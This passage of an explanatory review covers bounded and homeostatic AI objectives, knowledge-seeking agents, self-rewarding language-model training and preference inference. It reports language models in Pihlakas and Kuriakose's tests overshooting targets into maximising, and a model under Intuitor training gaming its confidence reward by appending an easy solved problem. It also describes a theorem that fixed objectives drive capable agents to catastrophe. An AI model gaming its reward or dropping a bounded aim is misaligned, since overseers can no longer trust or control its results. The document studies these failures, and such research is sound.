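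*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes a different remedy, in which the agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target. If a heating agent's target were a 0.99 probability of reaching the right temperature, it would gain nothing from using the generator to raise that probability to 0.999, because it would then miss its target. This solves the generator example, but it goes beyond ordinary homeostasis, which sets a target for the temperature, not for the probability of reaching it. Many plans, including destructive ones, could also give a probability of exactly 0.99, so the designer would need another rule for choosing among them.

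### Scores that flatten out

Pihlakas's squared penalty and his diminishing returns for aims such as saving money are both concave utility functions, in which each further gain counts for less. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) produces diminishing returns with a logarithm to base 1.01, so raising a total from 110 to 120 is worth about 8.7, while raising it from 1,000 to 1,010 is worth 1. An agent with two such totals usually gains more by working on the smaller one. If it simply added up the amounts, it could put all its effort into whichever was easier to raise.

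The squared penalty limits how much an agent can gain, because it can do no better than reach the target, but not how much it can lose. A 1% chance of being 100 units from the target carries an expected penalty of 0.01 × 100², or 100, the same as being 10 units away for certain. The agent may therefore go to great lengths to prevent an unlikely disaster. Pihlakas also recognises that an aim the agent can never meet would stay furthest from its target for ever and take up all the agent's attention, so the agent has to be able to give some aims up.

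He also warns against balancing too often. An agent that ran back and forth between food and water at every step would spend its time travelling and get too little of both.

### Trained agents in small worlds

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) tests whether standard learning agents can manage bounded aims. The November 2025 version has eight main benchmarks and a simpler practice one, all on a walled five-by-five grid. In the practice benchmark, the agent only has to eat as much as it can. Two benchmarks add dangerous tiles or wandering predators. In the homeostasis benchmarks, the agent loses points for having too little or too much food, and some also include drink, gold and silver. In another, food grows back slowly when little is left, and in the last, two agents share one food tile.

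Pihlakas trained agents with three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three network designs, for about a million steps. He repeated this 100 times and tested every trained agent for 100 episodes of 400 steps. For comparison, he tested a random agent and one that followed handwritten rules. He tested the language model GPT-4o mini only once per world because of the cost. The table gives average scores when the layout changed between episodes, using each algorithm's best network design.

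| World | Random | DQN | PPO | A2C | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 19.88 | 9.46 | 0.62 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food homeostasis | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.29 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink homeostasis | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.48 | −184.54 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, with gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −182.92 | −183.06 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
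| Sustainability | 9.04 | 1.91 | 4.67 | 1.66 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Sharing food | −87.45 | −81.79 | −88.87 | −88.99 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

DQN and GPT-4o mini were almost perfect at finding food, but no better than random at keeping the amount they ate within limits. When the layout stayed the same, the best DQN score for food homeostasis rose to −72.91, still far below the score of the handwritten rules. The failures of PPO and A2C are weaker evidence, because both had trouble even with unlimited food. In the sustainability world, random behaviour did best because the agent took so long to find the food that the food had time to spread.

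These scores combine the penalties for hunger and overeating, so they don't show which mistake the agents made. Other learners have coped with set points, including Yoshida's agent with the three food dispensers. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) reports that dividing a learner into modules helps it manage several needs at once. Pihlakas's results are good evidence that a bounded reward doesn't automatically produce bounded behaviour. They can't settle the dispute about the heated room, which is about what an agent would do if it were good at holding its target.

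### Language models that overshoot

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested the same ideas on language models, using text-based tasks. The February 2026 version of their paper covers Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. At every step, the model receives the current levels, the history and a separate reward for each aim, and outputs how much to take. The four tasks are to harvest a resource that grows back, keep one quantity near a target, keep two quantities near their targets, and build up two totals evenly.

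In the harvesting task, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed regrowth, while GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up and then took too little. Both models mostly succeeded with one target. With two, they sometimes pushed one quantity far past its target, although the quantities were independent. In one run, GPT-4o mini was within 5 units of both targets at step 41, but it then kept adding to one quantity, which ended 227 units too high. In another run, it added increasing amounts, reaching 325 units in a single step, with the quantity almost 11,000 above a target of 100.

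Each unit taken was worth 1 point, but a quantity more than 10 units from its target incurred a penalty of ten times its distance from the target. In that last run, the model therefore gained 325 points for the step and faced a penalty of about 110,000, so its action was not a sensible way to pursue reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that it may have been copying its own recent actions or reverting to a habit of maximising, but they have not established the cause.

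In the task with two totals, one run of Claude 3.5 Haiku raised the first total to 1,076 and left the second at 154. Telling the models to balance the totals improved results but did not prevent such failures.

The paper gives no overall failure rates, so it is hard to say how common this is. Its abstract says the failures emerge "reliably" after a good start, while a follow-up post, *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, says models "occasionally" flip into maximising. Both models date from 2024, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave open how to test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Neither model was trained on the rewards, so the experiment concerns aims given in a prompt, not a learned reward function or a meta-objective. It shows that a model can appear to understand a bounded aim and still stop following it.

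### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them will lead a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. They call such objectives consequentialist.

The paper defines a catastrophe as an outcome worse than some threshold between two baselines. The first is a robot with an untrained network, which will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function and may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

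In their model, a designer has true preferences r* and gives the agent an approximate reward function r̂ before it learns about its environment. The agent then finds the best policy for r̂. For the average result to reach the safety threshold, the approximation must satisfy

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p

where I is the number of bits that r̂ carries about r*. D is larger when a random objective does much worse than the threshold, and p is the average chance that a capable agent can bring about even the most attainable outcome. A small p matters because a safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so r̂ must also identify many fallbacks.

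If the safety threshold is 0.5 and the term for a random objective is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, r̂ must then carry at least 2.3 million bits about the designer's preferences. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger numbers in practice. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

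The proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, and that preferences are independent of what the agent can achieve. Human preferences are more regular, since someone who hates a blackout on Monday will also hate one on Tuesday. A second theorem assumes that the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and gives a bound of the same form. The size of the bound for real preferences is still a matter of judgement.

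The theorem applies to bounded objectives too. Its proof doesn't require an unbounded objective, and a fixed set point scores the room's temperature regardless of how the agent achieved it. Many outcomes may tie for the top score, including some in which the room is at 20 degrees and the neighbours have no fuel. In the model, the agent breaks ties using a fixed list unrelated to what people want. Pihlakas expects a satisfied agent to rest instead. A penalty for effort could make the agent prefer resting, but the set point alone doesn't.

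The theorem would not cover an agent with some of the defenders' additions. If people keep revising the set points, the objective is no longer fixed, and Marklund and colleagues suggest continual learning of preferences as a possible remedy. They also prove that, under mild conditions, even a little information about preferences can produce better results than the harmless baseline if the agent optimises weakly enough. Penalising effort might weaken optimisation in a similar way. The theorem also does not cover training an agent to imitate human actions, because that training scores the actions themselves.

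The theorem applies to the reward function an agent ends up with, regardless of which judge selected it. An outer loop that scored candidate reward functions only by drive would give the agent very little information about what people want, beyond what the designer had put into the set points and the candidates.

### Why knowledge is harder to limit

Scoring by knowledge would have the same weakness, and a knowledge-seeking agent also has less reason to stop than the agent in the heated room. The heated-room agent can gain at most another 0.01 a day, or 0.001 once it has the generator. A small penalty for effort will eventually outweigh the remaining gain, at least if the agent's horizon is short.

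A knowledge-seeking agent reaches a limit only if it can learn everything there is to know. If it starts with 16 equally likely hypotheses, it can gain 4 bits in total and then has nothing left to learn, whereas a homeostatic agent that keeps a room warm may have to heat it again every night. In a very simple world, the knowledge-seeking agent might stop sooner. But in a world with billions of galaxies, it could learn as much from the hundredth telescope as from the first, so a penalty that stopped it from building the hundredth would probably have stopped it from building any.

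## How much human data the alternatives still need

A person would have to choose the penalty that stops a knowledge-seeking agent from building telescopes, but that choice doesn't require recordings of people. Defenders of knowledge and homeostasis are right that the measures themselves need no human data, since a computer can count bits or read a battery level without it. It is less clear that anyone can get a useful agent from these measures without using human data somewhere else.

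### Data and design

Human data and human design require different amounts of input from people. A robot that imitates nurses needs many hours of recordings, and more when it moves to another ward, while a robot that keeps its battery at 80% needs only that number from its designer. If the designer picks it from 100 possible percentages, the choice carries about 6.6 bits of information (log₂ 100).

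A design choice can still depend on a lot of human data. If a hospital robot has to keep patients' blood pressure near a set point, the designer enters only one number, but doctors had to study thousands of patients to find it. Choosing which quantities to regulate and how much each one matters also depends on this kind of research. A set point for a battery's charge doesn't, but it contains almost no information about what people want.

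Designers of knowledge-seeking agents choose what counts as knowledge. If a lost key could be in any of 64 squares, finding it is worth 6 bits to an agent whose model has 64 squares, but 2 bits to one whose model has four rooms. An agent whose model has no variable for pain gains nothing by finding out who is in pain. Orseau's agents avoid this by considering every computable world, but the starting weight they give each world depends on the programming language the designer uses to measure program length.

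Human data is easiest to overlook when it is built into the training environment. If Burda and colleagues' curiosity-driven agents did well because of how game designers lay out levels, the games already reflected what those designers had learned about players.

Somebody also has to decide when to end training. The PRIME agents eventually stopped going to the maze's exit, and only someone who already cared about the exit would know to end training before that happened.

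### Borrowing a sense of what is interesting

An agent can use learning progress to choose what to practise next. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) point out that such an agent could spend forever rearranging silverware, because it can always get better at one more slightly different arrangement. They think hand-written formulas for interestingness keep failing like this, so they instead used a language model to judge what is interesting.

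They tested the idea in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They counted 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood, and added 90 dull variations, such as collecting two or three pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. GPT-3 was given the tasks the agent already did well and a few examples, and predicted which other tasks a person would find interesting. The agent then practised the tasks predicted to be dull a thousand times less often. It still received a reward of 1 for completing a task, so GPT-3 selected the tasks but was neither the reward nor the meta-objective.

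Agents that practised random tasks learned 3 of the 15 interesting ones. Learning progress alone raised this to 9, and adding GPT-3 raised it to 14. The researchers had put learning progress at a disadvantage by adding six dull tasks for every interesting one. But the agents with GPT-3 also learned more tasks overall, 82 against 55, which is stronger evidence that GPT-3 helped.

This still uses human data, but indirectly. People had to label just the examples in the prompt, but GPT-3 could label the other tasks only because it had trained on a huge amount of text in which people write about what interests and bores them. In a later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the language model also writes the code for new training worlds, so human text influences the worlds as well as the choice of tasks.

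### Rewarding a language model for its confidence

Language models offer a more direct test of whether a system can improve using only signals it produces itself. In these experiments the internal signal is the reward, and no outer loop selects it. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which rewards a model only for confidence in its own answers. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its confidence at that step is

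C = −(1/V) Σ ln(V·p)

where V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, p is the probability of each one, and the sum covers them all. With only two tokens, C is 0 if each has a probability of 0.5, and 0.51 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The reward is the average of C over the whole answer. This is closer to avoiding surprise than to seeking knowledge.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared Intuitor with training on the correct answers and with training on a vote, in which the model's most common answer to each problem counts as correct. The table gives the percentage of test problems each version solved.

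| Training | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting what code outputs (CRUXEval-O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Own confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor's reward contains no information about the right answers. It still did nearly as well on mathematics as training that rewarded correct answers, and it did better on code, which none of the training problems involved.

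Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model, at first responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and solved 9% of the harder problems. After ten updates with Intuitor, it solved 36.8%. Those updates used 1,280 problems without answers, so it can hardly have learned much mathematics from them. The gain more likely came from learning to respond in a form that let it use mathematics it had already picked up from human text.

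The model can also learn to exploit the reward. When a frozen copy of the original model measured the confidence, the model in training learned to add an easy, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its reward, but its accuracy collapsed after about 100 updates. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by updating the copy that measured the confidence along with the model in training.

### When confidence stops helping

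*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains such gains as sharpening, in which training makes a model more likely to give answers it already favoured. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as points for a correct answer.) When the reward comes from a majority vote, one round of training can raise the probability p of the majority answer to at most

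p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β determines how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. If β is 1 and the model gives an answer 60% of the time, three rounds can raise this to 80%, 92% and 97%. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

He et al. also trained a small Qwen model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one.

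Training with five internal rewards on a set of about 17,000 problems produced early gains, followed by decline. Self-certainty, the measure Intuitor uses, was among the slowest to decline. Even with the most stable settings found, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates. One reward, the probability of the whole answer, led to very short answers, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewards for low entropy led to repetition, which is easy to predict. This closely resembles the dark-room problem, in which an agent minimizes surprise by staying where nothing changes.

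Training on only 32 or 128 problems did not cause a collapse. The most revealing test used 32 problems chosen so that the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model more confident in its wrong answers, but its scores on two other sets of competition problems went up. It can't have learned mathematics from wrong answers, so it was almost certainly making better use of abilities it already had.

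The starting model also affected how long training lasted. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 updates, while a version with further supervised training lasted longer. None of these experiments started with an untrained network. An untrained network's most probable answers would be gibberish, and a reward for confidence would make them more probable.

Two papers from later in 2026 qualify this account. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds that models that start confident never collapse, even with much longer training, so decline may not be inevitable. But a model can avoid collapse without learning anything new. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports better results from comparing patterns of certainty across several answers instead of rewarding average certainty, though the rewards still come entirely from the model's own probabilities.

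*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) kept training stable by leaving out majority answers that were wrong. This requires knowing the right answers, so the paper proposes acquiring some of them. He and colleagues also rely on correct answers, in a test they say needs none. They propose using the time to collapse as a quick test of which models are worth training, but they define collapse as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1%, and they measure reward accuracy against the correct answers.

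### Tasks a model sets itself

Intuitor still needed people to supply the questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own questions. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out the output, the input or the program, whichever is missing. The computer also checks the answer by running code, so the reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

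The model is also rewarded for proposing useful tasks. If it solves a task in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for proposing that task is 1 − s, except that a task it never solves gets no reward. The reward is 0.875 for a task solved once in eight attempts and 0.125 for one solved seven times. Like learning progress, this rule favours tasks that are hard but possible.

A version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for code improved its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on problems collected by people used 57,000 of them and scored 48.6. This is good evidence that a model can do without a human problem set at this stage.

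"Zero data" applies only to that stage, because the models had already trained on human text and code. The gain also depended heavily on the starting model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same method raised the average only from 16.0 to 19.2. An untrained network would almost never write a program that runs, so it would receive almost only penalties. AlphaZero could start without human games because even random moves in Go eventually produce a winner.

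People also designed the programming language, the kinds of task and the rules for checking them. He and colleagues expect outside checks like these to improve models further than rewards based on the model's own confidence can, because a proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the model improves. That seems right for code and proofs, but there is no such program to check whether a patient is comfortable.

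### What a tidy room records

The state of the world is another possible source of information about people for defenders of environmental equilibrium. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Its user, Alice, forgot to tell it not to break the vase. But the vase is still whole even though Alice has been walking around the room, which suggests that she has been avoiding it.

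Suppose three of the four shortest routes across the room go through the vase. Someone who doesn't care about it will leave it whole with a probability of 1/4 on each crossing, and someone who cares always will. If the robot starts with even odds, one crossing by Alice raises the probability that she cares to 80%, and two raise it to 94%. The algorithm does this for every reward function r it considers, by adding up all the pasts that could have led to the present state s:

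p(s | r) = Σ p(past, s | r)

It then prefers reward functions that make the present state probable. This is inverse reinforcement learning from a single observation, with no demonstrations.

Shah and colleagues compared the inferring robot with a simpler one that avoids changing anything. Both avoided breaking the vase. In a room with a moving toy train, the simpler robot broke the train to keep it from moving. In a garden with two apples in a basket, the inferring robot worked out that Alice wanted apples and picked more, while the simpler one did nothing. But when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it, so the inferring robot broke it, while the simpler one did not.

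This supports the equilibrium position, because keeping a human-made place stable protects many things that nobody thought to list. But the agent still relies on human data, because a tidy room is a record of human behaviour that takes no effort to collect.

The record is misleading when the present state is bad. If a robot arrives the day after a flood and its score depends on stability, it loses points for drying the wet carpets. A robot that infers what the owners want might decide that they like wet carpets, if it believes they had time to dry them. It could also miss things that people want but did not bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere, an example from Shah and colleagues. A robot that avoided all change would at least leave the oxygen alone. The record also becomes less useful over time, because after a year of the robot's work the room reflects the robot's behaviour as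 well as Alice's.

Their method relied on hand-written descriptions of small grid worlds and full knowledge of how those worlds work. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced these with learned models and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state. However, that state came from a policy that already had the skill, not from an environment people had lived in.

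### Signals that evolution supplied

Infants are born with a good deal of guidance, even though they seem to learn without a designer. Dupoux and colleagues describe a learner with one system for learning by observation, another for learning by action, and a controller that switches between them and directs attention. They propose that evolution fixes the controller. Development also makes early learning easier, since babies begin with blurred vision and limited muscle control. In AI, engineers currently do the controller's work by selecting data and planning each stage of training.

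The controller responds to several kinds of signals. A measure of knowledge could supply prediction error and uncertainty, and a homeostatic measure could supply hunger and pain. But animals also respond to faces, direct gaze and displays of dominance, and neither measure supplies signals for these.

Some of these signals are simple. According to Dupoux and colleagues, infants' preference for faces is a preference for a dark T shape on a white background. A programmer could easily write a detector for that. Knowing which detectors to write is harder, and a programmer who consulted studies of infants, or a language model, would be using human data again.

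Dupoux and colleagues would instead have an outer loop evolve the controller in simulated worlds. Attention to faces presumably helped human infants because the faces belonged to people who fed, protected and taught them, so the outer loop would select for it only if the simulated worlds contained caregivers who did the same. The paper describes such social agents as especially hard to add at scale, and making them behave like real people would probably take a lot of data about real people.
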